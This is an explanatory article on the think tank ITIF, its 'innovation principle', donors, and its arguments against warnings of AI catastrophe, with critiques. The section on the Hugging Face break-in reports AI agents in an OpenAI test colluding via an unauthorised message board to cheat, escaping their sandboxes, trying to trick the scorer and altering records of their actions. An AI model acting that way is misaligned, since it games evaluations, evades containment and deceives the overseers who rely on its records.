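# The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation and its case against AI alarm

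## What is ITIF, and what does it mean by the innovation principle?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a nonprofit think tank in Washington, D.C., that presses governments to speed up technological innovation. The economist Robert Atkinson founded it in 2006. It works on subjects including broadband, drug development and trade, and for more than a decade it has also argued that artificial intelligence (AI) is not dangerous enough to need special restraint. It holds that exaggerated fear of AI does more harm than AI itself is likely to do.

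Atkinson, who came from the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist Democratic think tank, calls ITIF's approach innovation economics. In this view, growth comes mainly from new technology, and markets need some help from the state to produce it. ITIF says it has faith in business, including large corporations, but it also wants "limited, but smart state action", such as public support for research, skills and key industries. It claims credit for the idea behind the regional technology hubs in the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. A libertarian who opposes regulation on principle would oppose most of that spending too. ITIF has a narrower objection to AI rules, which is that it thinks most of them do more harm than good.

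Two former members of Congress, the Republican Philip English and the Democrat Ron Kind, chair ITIF's board, which has had one chair from each party since its founding. Much of ITIF's work on AI comes from its Center for Data Innovation, which promotes policies that favour the use of data. The Center also devised the "tech panic cycle", a model of how fears of new technology rise and fade. Daniel Castro joined ITIF in 2007 and long directed the Center. ITIF announced on 16 September 2025 that he would be its next president (ITIF, 2025), and he took office on 4 May 2026 (ITIF, 2026). Older descriptions, including one still on ITIF's website in July 2026, name Atkinson as president.

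### Who pays for ITIF

Contributions and grants made up about nine-tenths of ITIF's $5.8 million income in the year to February 2025, according to its tax return, which appears in Civic Intelligence's *Information Technology and Innovation*. ITIF spent $6.9 million that year. Its income had fallen every year since peaking at $8.3 million three years earlier.

ITIF also names the supporters who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, but not how much each gave. In July 2026 its *Our Supporters* list included several of the companies with the most at stake in AI policy. Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft develop large AI models, and NVIDIA, Intel, Qualcomm, Samsung and TSMC design or make chips. OpenAI was not on the list, though one donor is anonymous. Many of the other supporters are telephone and cable companies, drug makers and film studios, along with a few charitable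 foundations.

Critics say this money influences ITIF's work. In February 2017 ITIF published a study complaining that press coverage of technology had become too negative. A Gizmodo writer responded by listing what industry groups had given ITIF between the 2011 and 2014 tax years: $235,000 from the wireless companies' association, $220,000 from the cable companies' association, $199,015 from the Information Technology Industry Council and $174,000 from the film studios' association. The cable lobby opposed city-run broadband and net-neutrality rules, and ITIF had criticised people who campaigned for them.

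A spokesperson replied that no supporter provided more than a single-digit percentage of the budget, and that donors had no say in the analysis, much as a newspaper's advertisers have no say in its reporting. That is a fair answer to the charge that one company dictates ITIF's conclusions, but it does less to address the worry that relying on many technology companies, which often want similar things from Washington, will lead ITIF to favour certain topics and researchers. ITIF also has industry ties beyond donations. Its treasurer, Jason Oxman, has headed the Information Technology Industry Council, and ITIF's latest tax return shows that it paid the council $132,000 for personnel services and shared office space.

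ITIF's defenders usually point to its work on online piracy. In ITIF's *Steal These Policies* (2009), Castro and two colleagues asked governments to do more against piracy, and their proposals fed into the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), a bill that Congress debated in 2011. ITIF acknowledged that many of its supporters disagreed. Google, one of its donors, opposed the bill, and *Hollywood, Silicon Valley spar over online piracy bill* (Lefkow, 2011) described the company as the only opponent facing five supporters of the bill at a House hearing. But the film studios' association, which backed the bill, was also giving money to ITIF in those years. Techdirt's *Think Tank That First Proposed SOPA Now Claims 'Proof'* (2016), a hostile blog post, suggested that entertainment and telecoms money explained ITIF's positions.

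So the episode is decent evidence that ITIF will oppose Google, but weak evidence that it will oppose its donors as a group. ITIF has at least been consistent. *US advocacy body calls for site-blocking* (Mann, 2025) reported that ITIF was still urging Congress to block foreign piracy sites in June 2025, and the studios' association is still a supporter.

### The two principles

The precautionary principle is the rule that governments should restrict a technology that may cause serious harm until there is good evidence that it is safe. Under ITIF's innovation principle, governments should instead presume that new technology is beneficial, let it proceed, and deal with specific harms if they arise. *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Castro and McLaughlin, 2019) is ITIF's main statement of how the two principles apply to AI.

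Castro and McLaughlin say the two principles differ mainly in who has to prove what. Under precaution, the people who propose a technology must show that it will not harm the public. Under the innovation principle, a government should regulate only if it has reason to expect that the harm would be more than minor and that market forces, liability law and existing statutes will not deal with it. Even then, it should choose the rule that hinders innovators least and aim penalties at those who cause harm. Castro and McLaughlin accept safety standards for self-driving cars, for example, but object when a state limits the cars to protect drivers' jobs. Their model is early American internet policy, which they credit with the growth of the country's digital economy.

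They also make an exception for some technologies, such as nuclear power, where they say precaution "makes sense" because a mistake can be catastrophic. This concession matters because the people most alarmed about AI consider it at least as dangerous as nuclear power. These people worry about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. They usually describe a path from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, to superintelligence, which far exceeds them. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals that its designers and users intend, and the danger arises if that work fails.

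In the 2019 report, Castro and McLaughlin spend little more than a paragraph on this. They call Elon Musk's warnings about AI nonsense and quote two specialists in support, one of whom compared the chance of a researcher building a murderous AI to that of someone accidentally building the space station out of Lego. Neither quotation comes with an argument. Castro and McLaughlin therefore assume that AI falls outside the nuclear exception, and they give readers who doubt this little reason to change their minds.

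### Ten costs of precaution

Most of the report is about nearer-term policies. Castro and McLaughlin list eleven that they consider precautionary, some already law and others only proposed. Four are bans on lethal autonomous weapons, government use of facial recognition, self-driving cars and delivery robots. Three make companies seek permission first: a national board to license major algorithms, permits to slow the arrival of driverless trucks, and the waivers that American aviation rules then required for drone deliveries. The other four impose conditions: consent before a company scans a face, restrictions on road tests, explanations for algorithmic decisions, and human review of those decisions.

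From these policies they derive ten costs, which fall into four groups.

| Where the cost falls | Costs | An example from the report |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Slower and dearer development; less innovation; lower-quality AI | New York made companies test self-driving cars under police escort at their own expense, and very little testing took place there |
| The wider economy | Less adoption of AI; less growth | A right to human review takes away much of the time that automation saves |
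| Consumers | Fewer options; higher prices; worse service | Google blocked its Arts and Culture app, which matches users' faces to paintings, in Illinois and Texas because of their biometric laws |
| Society and the state | Fewer social benefits; weaker competitiveness and national security | Limits on driverless trucks forgo the fuel that they could save by driving close together |

ITIF's argument about explanations is an example of this reasoning. Suppose a law lets hospitals use only AI systems whose decisions they can explain. Researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York trained a system called Deep Patient on the records of 700,000 people. It weighs hundreds of variables and predicts a wide range of diseases, including schizophrenia, which doctors struggle to foresee. Even its developers find it hard to tell why it flags a given patient. To comply with the law, the hospital would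 have to switch to a simpler system with fewer variables, which would tend to predict less well. Some patients would then learn of an illness later than they might have. The hospital can check Deep Patient without an explanation by comparing its predictions with who actually falls ill.

Castro and McLaughlin address the objection that AI may be able to offer both accuracy and explanation, as in the system that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built in 2018 to diagnose disease from eye scans and show doctors the features it detected. They answer that one of the world's leading AI companies worked on this for nearly two years, and that a general requirement for explanations would shut out firms with less expertise.

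This example favours their side because a hospital treats many patients and can count errors as they occur. Checking results is a poorer safeguard when outcomes take decades to appear or when the first serious failure would do too much harm.

Castro and McLaughlin's figures for the total cost of precaution are less certain than their individual cases because they are projections. They cite a forecast by the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers that AI could raise world output by 14 percent by 2030, and an estimate by Intel and a research firm that driverless vehicles could create an economy worth $7 trillion by 2050. Intel had a commercial interest in the driverless vehicle estimate. Many of the benefits Castro and McLaughlin count were speculative, although they tell governments not to let speculative concerns hold back concrete benefits.

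The report ends with five recommendations:

- Hold the operator of an AI system, meaning whoever deploys it, accountable for the results. Regulators would ask whether consumers suffered injury, whether the operator had adequate controls, and whether it put errors right. Penalties would rise with negligence and harm. An amusement park in Illinois that scanned a boy's thumb for a season pass, and did no damage by it, should owe little or nothing.
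- Encourage pilot programmes. One example is a six-month trial in Hungary, Latvia and Greece of a system that reads travellers' facial gestures at the border.
- Help displaced workers into new jobs, as Scandinavian countries do, instead of slowing automation.
- Judge AI by the standard that applies to people. The advocacy group Access Now had calculated that facial recognition with 99.9 percent accuracy would still misidentify 76,000 of the 76 million people who arrived in the United States in 2016. Castro and McLaughlin ask how many of those travellers human officers would misidentify.
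- Regulate particular uses, sector by sector, and do not create a single regulator for all AI.

The first recommendation works best when the operator can see the risk. A bank is well placed to test lending software it designed itself, but it knows much less about why a general-purpose model rented from another company behaves as it does. In that case, a rule that spares the developer exempts the party that knows the most.

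### When is it better to block a technology?

A simple illustration, which is not ITIF's own, puts both principles on one scale. A regulator must either allow a technology or block it, without knowing whether it is harmful. Let *p* be the chance that it is. Allowing a harmful technology brings a loss *L*, and blocking a safe one forfeits a benefit *B*. The other two outcomes are correct decisions and cost nothing. The expected cost of allowing the technology is then *pL*, and the expected cost of blocking it is (1 − *p*)*B*. Blocking is better when

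*pL* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as *p* > *B*/(*B* + *L*).

If the loss and the benefit are equal, the regulator should block only when harm is more likely than not. If the loss is nine times the benefit (*L* = 9*B*), the threshold drops to 10 percent, and at ninety-nine times (*L* = 99*B*) it drops to 1 percent.

In these terms, the innovation principle is a claim that most innovations have a small *p* and a modest *L*. Castro and McLaughlin therefore believe that a regulator who always demanded proof of safety would usually make the worse mistake. That seems right for delivery robots. The worst they are likely to do is injure some pedestrians, and a city can take them off the pavement the next day. The nuclear exception also fits the formula, because a very large *L* justifies precaution even when an accident is improbable.

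The formula requires a value for *p*, which nobody knows for a new technology. ITIF relies on historical examples instead. Castro and McLaughlin cite towns that tried to ban the motor car, a New Jersey town that in 1982 banned pedestrians from wearing a Walkman while crossing the street, and campaigners who warned that radio chips would turn passports into "terrorist beacons". These cases are hand-picked, and a more systematic search found few false alarms. In *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, the European Environment Agency (2013) examined 88 alleged false alarms and found only four genuine ones, including the scares over saccharin and food irradiation. Its cases come mostly from health and the environment, so they are weak evidence about software, and regulators can still respond to a real hazard with an overly burdensome rule. But the cases count against the idea that most past alarms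 were unfounded.

ITIF's advice to wait and then fix specific harms also changes the calculation, if someone can undo the harm. Let *r* be the share of the loss that a government can reverse or prevent once trouble appears. The loss from a wrong approval then shrinks to (1 − *r*)*L*. With *L* = 99*B* and *r* at 90 percent, the threshold for blocking rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent, and many technologies that looked too risky become worth trying. With *r* at zero, the threshold stays at 1 percent and waiting gains nothing. A company can delete a thumbprint and pay damages, but after extinction nobody would be left to write the corrective rule.

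Blocking a technology can do irreversible damage too. Castro and McLaughlin point to research suggesting that African countries' delays in approving genetically modified crops led to thousands of deaths from malnourishment, which lifting a ban later cannot undo. They add that a country that holds back AI may fall behind China. But a temporary restriction loses only the benefits the technology would have brought while the restriction lasted, and it may provide information about *p*. Which error is worse depends on the technology, so a general presumption in either direction will sometimes be wrong.

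Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Castro and McLaughlin attack a strong form of the precautionary principle, in which innovators must prove safety before they proceed. The best-known official version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, is milder. Under that version, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. ITIF's innovation principle also stops well short of its strongest possible form, because it allows targeted regulation.

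In a 2021 white paper, Rosner and Bakir called the choice between innovation and precaution a false one. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025), a paper on AI governance, makes a similar argument formally. The two rules are compatible in their weak forms, because both require a regulator to consider the harm of wrongly blocking a technology and the harm of wrongly allowing it. If one mistake would do far more harm than the other, the regulator should block or allow the technology to avoid that mistake. Otherwise, the best policy is to wait and monitor, for instance through a regulatory sandbox, a limited trial under official supervision that is similar to the pilot programmes ITIF recommends. According to the paper, this approach works poorly for general-purpose AI models because they have so many possible uses that nobody can credibly estimate how much harm a mistake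 would do.

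## Why does ITIF reject warnings that AI could destroy humanity?

By 2015 Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking had publicly said that very intelligent machines could threaten humanity. That June, ITIF held a panel on whether policymakers should worry. Stuart Russell, an AI professor at Berkeley, thought it would be hard to build human values into machines, partly because people disagree about what those values are. Nate Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. He said AI could be catastrophic if people handled it badly. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University thought the benefits outweighed the risks but still wanted more money for research into protections. The panelists' guesses about when superhuman AI would arrive ranged from 5 to 150 years.

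Atkinson agreed with Russell and Soares more than his later writing suggests. According to *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?*, ITIF's account of the event, he accepted that work on safety precautions should already be under way. But he worried about publicity, warning that if researchers dwelt on "doomsday scenarios", funding could dry up or a backlash could halt progress.

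### The Luddite Award

On 21 December 2015, ITIF (2015) named ten nominees for its annual Luddite Award. The original Luddites were English workers who smashed textile machines in the 1810s, and ITIF uses "neo-Luddite" for people and institutions that it says obstruct new technology. The nominees included "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse, campaigners for a ban on "killer robots", states that limited automatic licence-plate readers, and a group opposed to genetically modified food. The AI "alarmists" won in January 2016 with 27 percent of a public vote.

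Atkinson softened the insult when ITIF announced the result. He said neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite, and hardly anyone invested as much as Musk in AI research, including safety research. But he thought talk of "summoning the demon", Musk's phrase for developing AI, frightened the public and policymakers and would erode support for the field. He had made the same prediction in June.

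Russell had already replied with the physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015), they disagreed with ITIF on three points.

They objected to the label "Luddite". Thousands of AI researchers had signed open letters supporting work on beneficial AI and opposing autonomous weapons. Alan Turing, who founded computer science, and Norbert Wiener, who founded control theory, had also thought superhuman machines could be a problem. They wrote that if such people were Luddites, the word had "lost its meaning".

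They compared campaigners against autonomous weapons to the biologists and chemists who supported bans on biological and chemical weapons. Those bans did not stop either field from flourishing, and President Nixon had argued that giving up biological weapons would not weaken American security.

Russell and Tegmark's longest answer to Atkinson concerned research on long-term safety. He had written that superhuman AI was "a long, long way off" and that this should not be debatable. They replied that researchers did debate it, and that the hardest safety questions might take decades to answer, so a distant date was no reason to wait. Atkinson also worried about public support, but they argued that a visible failure, like the stock market's "Flash Crash", could damage confidence in AI more than any warning. The field had also attracted more investment than ever during the two years in which the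 debate had heated up. They cited $10 million from Musk and $15 million from the Leverhulme Trust's foundation for research on beneficial AI, and a billion-dollar commitment to the newly founded OpenAI, to which Musk was a large contributor.

The funding figures are strong evidence against Atkinson's prediction. Investment might have grown even faster without the warnings, but some of the new money came from people who gave because they were worried. Russell and Tegmark were less fair when they suggested that ITIF saw no need for safety research, since Atkinson had backed it on his own panel. He disagreed with them mainly about whether scientists should discuss the worst case in public.

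*Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, a February 2016 commentary in ACM Ubiquity, expresses some of ITIF's impatience. It agrees that alarms over vaccines and genetically modified food lacked evidence, but says the honest response to a mistaken worry is to point out the mistake.

### The 2016 report

Atkinson (2016) gave his reasons that June in *“It’s Going to Kill Us!” and Other Myths*, which listed five "myths": that AI will destroy most jobs, make people stupid, destroy privacy, enable bias and abuse, and exterminate humanity. He answered the first four largely by treating AI as one more tool. He argued, for instance, that savings from automation would create demand for other work and that existing privacy laws would cover data analysed by AI.

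He gave three arguments against the extinction "myth". The first was that progress was slower than people thought, because computer chips were improving less quickly and AI had advanced only modestly outside deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. He wrote that we would be lucky if machines became smart enough to make us a sandwich. The second was that machines and human minds were "completely different systems", so even major advances were highly unlikely to produce a machine with humanity's intellect, imagination or adaptability. The third was that people would keep control of any such machine because they would never build one unless it was largely safe.

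The forecast of slow progress was wrong. Atkinson was right that little was happening outside deep learning, but deep learning alone was enough for rapid progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR's original chart showed that length doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

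People who expected rapid progress underestimated it too. In January 2026, the best measured horizon on software tasks was about five hours, and Cotra guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, though the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours.

Atkinson's claim about minds is harder to judge. METR also tested models on work that needs judgment, and Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, so some of the gap Atkinson described remains. But a machine can outperform people without thinking as they do, as chess programs did long ago, so this difference offers people little protection. Taken literally, his sandwich remark has held up best,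 because household robots are still poor at general chores.

The argument that nobody would build an unsafe machine relies on the market, where customers avoid dangerous products. It works if the maker can recognise the danger and would bear the consequences. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged AI companies to slow down because their models' abilities were advancing faster than the safeguards. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed the call. These companies had evidently not waited for safeguards before building. A firm that stops alone may fall behind its rivals, and most of the people an uncontrolled system would harm are not the firm's customers.

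ITIF still expected slow progress in 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement comparing the extinction risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. ITIF fellow David Moschella replied in *There’s Little Evidence for Today’s AI Alarmism* (2023) that machines surpassing general human intelligence "won't happen for a very long time, if ever". He preferred a comparison with climate change, whose risks build up gradually and leave time to adjust. But the length of tasks AI can complete has been doubling every few months, which may leave less time to adjust than that comparison suggests.

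### Are past false alarms a fair sample?

ITIF's other main argument is historical. Grady and Castro (2023), in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, set out the tech panic cycle, a model that Castro and a colleague had first applied to privacy fears in 2015. It has four stages:

1. Trusting Beginnings: only inventors and specialists know the technology, and fear stays low until critics raise the alarm.
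2. Rising Panic: journalists, threatened industries and politicians repeat and inflate the fears, which peak at a "height of hysteria".
3. Deflating Fears: the public uses the technology, likes it, and sees that many of the predictions have not come true.
4. Moving On: the technology becomes ordinary, and the critics turn to something newer.

Grady and Castro trace the cycle through printed books, recorded sound and film. The composer John Philip Sousa warned in the 1900s that recordings would degrade musical skill, and in 1927 a Heidelberg physician blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. In 1942 the American musicians' union banned its members from making records. By then the public had taken to recorded music, and the union ended the ban in return for royalties. In May 2023, Grady and Castro placed generative AI, which produces text and images on request, in the second stage of the cycle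 and asked lawmakers to hold off until the fourth.

The model fits these cases well, but it does not allow for a fear that proves correct, so someone in the second stage cannot use it to tell whether the third will follow. Grady and Castro also picked technologies that we now know to be mostly harmless. All three were media, which could do harm only through what people read, heard or watched. A fair sample would also include warnings that proved right, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol. The European Environment Agency searched more widely and found few genuine false alarms, which suggests that the choice of cases matters a great deal.

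Successful warnings complicate the count further, because a warning can look foolish later if governments act on it and the harm never comes. A writer in ACM Ubiquity asked whether supporters of the Montreal Protocol, which removed ozone-destroying chemicals from commercial use, were Luddites too. Grady and Castro partly accept the point, writing that fears may fail to come true because "society and markets often adapted". The musicians' royalties in the history they wrote are an example.

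Extinction warnings pose a further problem because nobody would be left to record one that came true, so every past prediction of human extinction must look like a false alarm to anyone able to check. The record still gives reason to ask who benefits from a scare, and Grady and Castro note that alarm can attract funding. The same question applies to ITIF, whose supporters include companies that sell AI.

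### The collider and the search for AGI

Omaar presented a more careful version of ITIF's case to a US Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios" in December 2023. *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* describes three ways superintelligent AI could in theory cause an existential disaster. It might behave in harmful ways its makers did not intend, a malicious group might use it to design a pathogen, or it might upset the balance of nuclear deterrence.

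Omaar, a policy analyst at ITIF, compared fears about AI with those about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Before it started in 2008, some people feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It did not, and Omaar argued that halting the research would have been a mistake. But Omaar added that the absence of a catastrophe was no reason to ignore risks, and that policymakers could not know which AI experts were right.

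The physicists had better grounds for confidence than AI developers do. Cosmic rays had struck the Earth at higher energies than the collider's for billions of years without destroying it, and AI has no such natural test. Omaar's own statement describes AI safety research as "still nascent" and lacking the well-understood mechanisms of climate science, which makes it hard to rule out a disaster by calculation.

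Omaar proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would agree on a definition of AGI, develop tests for it, and plan whom to alert if a system passed. Companies would take part voluntarily, and whistleblowers could report to it. The institute would be useful if society had time to respond after the alarm. But governments can influence whether companies build AGI, whereas astronomers have no influence over whether aliens exist.

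In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) told the same forum that acting only after detection would be too late. He agreed that the AI systems of the time posed no existential threat. But he argued that developers "grow" these systems through training and do not understand how the results work, so they cannot reliably give them the goals they want. A much more intelligent system could harm people without hating them, just as humans have wiped out many species merely by pursuing other goals. Bourgon therefore wanted governments to prevent smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe.

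### Castro's five conditions

By September 2026, some of the starkest warnings were coming from inside AI companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building advanced AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, personally put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop gradually and safely, now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

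Castro, by then ITIF's president, answered on 16 September in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*. He wrote that there was "no empirical basis" for a figure like Hubinger's. No AI system has ever tried to exterminate humanity on its own initiative, so there is no record from which to calculate a frequency, and no model converts today's abilities into a probability of extinction. He added that the scenario requires five things to happen:

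1. An AI system becomes vastly more capable.
2. It has goals that conflict with human interests.
3. It gains enough autonomy and resources to act on them.
4. People fail to detect or contain it.
5. It overcomes whatever technical, institutional or physical obstacles remain.

The chance that five conditions all hold is never higher than the chance of the least likely one, and is usually much lower. If the conditions were independent and equally likely, for example, a 30 percent chance of each would give about a 0.2 percent chance of all five. A 60 percent chance of each would give 8 percent, and a 90 percent chance would give 59 percent. The number of conditions therefore cannot show that the risk is small without an argument that particular conditions are improbable.

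The steps are probably not independent either. Suppose competition between AI companies is equally likely to be fierce or mild, and each step has a 0.9 chance if it is fierce and 0.3 if it is mild. Each step then has a 0.6 chance overall. But the chance of all five is 59 percent in the fierce case and 0.2 percent in the mild one, which averages to about 30 percent, nearly four times the 8 percent that independence would give. Dependence can also make disaster less likely. Castro argues that more capable AI could help researchers find weaknesses and test safeguards, in which case the first step would make the fourth less likely. His chain also covers only one route to disaster, and it leaves out Omaar's example of deliberate misuse, in which a person supplies the harmful goal.

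Castro is right that Hubinger's figure is a personal judgment. But the lack of data counts equally against a confident estimate of 0.1 percent, because nobody can show that the odds are low. When the possible loss is vast and permanent, weighing the harm of needless restriction against the harm of too little restriction can favour restricting AI even if the risk is only a few percent.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to fixed odds for a different reason. He argues that AI development is not a roll of "grim cosmic dice", because the risk depends on how carefully companies train their models and whether they hold back when something looks wrong. On that view, an extinction estimate is partly a forecast of how companies and governments will behave, and it should change when their behavior does.

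### The break-in at Hugging Face

Castro wrote that researchers had demonstrated pieces of his chain "in controlled settings". That is true of many experiments, but in July 2026 AI agents in a test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a separate company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated how the agents behaved, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarised the findings.

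OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in separate sandboxes, closed environments meant to isolate them. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Some also tried to alter the records of what they had done.

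In this episode the agents pursued an aim their developer did not intend, gained access to outside resources and got around their containment. These are modest versions of Castro's second, third and fourth conditions, and they occurred together. Detection was also slow. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI later disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

The incident is much weaker evidence for the rest of the chain. The agents were trying to get a better score, and the investigators found that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Nothing they did showed that they could overcome a determined human response. The inquiry also covered little more than a week of activity and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. But The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

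### What ITIF has changed since 2015

ITIF no longer dismisses the people who issue these warnings. Castro wrote in 2026 that the AI executives' expertise was "worth considering", and that the present limits of AI did not mean superintelligence was "impossible or distant". Atkinson and Moschella had both treated it as remote. When two members of Congress proposed a ban on superintelligence that September, ITIF (2026) called the ban "a profound mistake" but acknowledged that advanced AI "presents real questions". Castro also wanted governments and companies to take steps such as testing for dangerous capabilities, strengthening containment and researching alignment.

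Atkinson had already endorsed safety research in 2015 and again in his 2016 report. Castro still cites the collider as a historical comparison, along with "grey goo", the fear that self-copying nanomachines would consume the world. Above all, ITIF still expects those who predict catastrophe to produce the evidence and opposes slowing AI down while they look for it. Atkinson feared in 2015 that their warnings would cost the field its research money, while Castro was concerned in 2026 that they would lead governments to slow, pause or ban the development of advanced AI.

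## Which AI rules does ITIF oppose, and which does it accept?

ITIF accepts some AI rules if they meet certain conditions. Castro (2023), in *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation*, advised governments to try industry codes of practice first, because companies can write and update them faster than legislators can. A government that still wanted to regulate should follow ten principles:

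1. Hold AI to the standard that applies to people. Most state bars restrict who may offer legal services, which Castro says holds back AI legal tools even if they work as well as a lawyer.
2. Regulate performance instead of process. A lender should have to show that its credit model assesses risk accurately for every protected group, but the law should not dictate its training data.
3. Regulate sectors instead of technologies. Safety rules already treat a surgeon's scalpel and a cook's knife differently.
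4. Address the whole problem. A ban on police facial recognition would leave every other cause of wrongful arrest in place.
5. Define AI precisely. An early version of the EU's AI Act would probably have covered Microsoft Excel.
6. Enforce existing rules. Employment discrimination is illegal whether a manager or a program rejects the applicant.
7. Make sure the benefits exceed the costs, including indirect costs such as lost investment.
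8. Choose the most efficient way to reach the goal.
9. Treat firms equally, whatever their size or home country.
10. Seek expertise, for instance through regulatory sandboxes.

These principles suit lending well because banks can check a model against years of repayment records. Nobody has comparable records for the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon. Regulating by sector also leaves a gap, since a hospital and a hacker can use the same general-purpose model, and no health or transport regulator oversees how its developer trains it.

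### Sorting 28 concerns

*Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* (Omaar and Castro, 2024) reviews 28 common worries about AI and proposes a response to each. It recommends regulation for ten, and rules specific to AI for only four.

| Response | Concerns | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 5 | Mass unemployment; technology monopolies; unhealthy attachment to AI companions |
| General measures short of regulation | 5 | Displaced workers; political bias in chatbots |
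| AI-specific measures short of regulation | 8 | Discrimination; cyberattacks; superintelligence |
| General regulation | 6 | Data breaches; deceptive election media; easier access to bioweapons |
| AI-specific regulation | 4 | Government surveillance; fraud using cloned voices |

Mass unemployment is one concern that Omaar and Castro think needs no new law. They said the fear usually relies on the "lump of labor fallacy", the idea that an economy has a fixed amount of work. Productivity had grown for a century, yet unemployment was near a record low. They expected more people to change jobs and wanted governments to help them do so. They set aside the possibility that AGI would make most workers redundant, because AGI "may take decades or may never fully materialize". That argument has weakened because Castro accepted in 2026 that superintelligence might not be distant.

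Omaar and Castro want a general law on deceptive election media. In June 2023, Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign shared an advertisement with AI-generated images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the former health official. Omaar and Castro want states to forbid campaigns from knowingly distributing deceptive media that harms a candidate's reputation, unless it is clearly labeled as fake. The law would apply whether the campaign used AI or ordinary editing software, but it would not cover social networks.

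Voice cloning, by contrast, calls for a rule about AI. Fraud was already illegal, but AI has defeated a safeguard against it. Some banks verify customers over the phone by their voices, which a program trained on a few social media clips can now imitate. Omaar and Castro want financial regulators to stop banks from relying on voice alone.

The other three AI-specific proposals are Justice Department guidelines on when police need a warrant to use AI, possible bans on government use of AI for some high-stakes decisions, and national databases of AI incidents and vulnerabilities. None would restrict a company that trains a powerful model. But ITIF does accept advance checks when the government is the customer. Omaar and Castro also want federal officials to review new AI products for police before they are deployed, to make sure they respect constitutional rights.

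Omaar and Castro were also more open to regulation in the 2024 paper than the Center had been in May 2023, when it called on policymakers to "hit pause" on new rules for generative AI, according to ITIF's *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the “Height of Hysteria”*. They proposed a rule for voice cloning, which is a form of generative AI.

### What would the EU AI Act cost?

The Center's best-known criticism of a specific law is of the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021. The draft banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set heavy requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. Providers of high-risk systems would have to run a quality management system, document how the AI works, assess whether it complies, and monitor it after sale.

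That July the Center put the cost at €31 billion over five years, reaching €10.9 billion a year by 2025. Mueller added in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* that the Act would cut AI investment by almost 20 percent. A small firm with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, or about 40 percent of its profits. The total left out losses that are harder to measure. ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) listed these as deterred investment, slower adoption of digital technology and the departure of entrepreneurs.

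The underlying figures came from a study for the Commission by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, and two partners. CEPS objected to how the Center had used them. In CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), its researchers inferred that the Center had taken their estimate that compliance adds 17 percent to the cost of an AI system and multiplied it by the highest forecast of all AI investment from 2021 to 2025. They identified two errors:

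- Most of the duties apply only to high-risk systems. CEPS had assumed these were 10 percent of the total, and the Commission expected between 5 and 15 percent.
- The full 17 percent applies only to a company that meets none of the requirements already. Most firms test their products for accuracy anyway.

If costs fall in proportion to coverage, correcting the first error alone to 10 percent coverage reduces the estimate from €31 billion to about €3 billion over five years, before subtracting the cost of any work that firms would do anyway.

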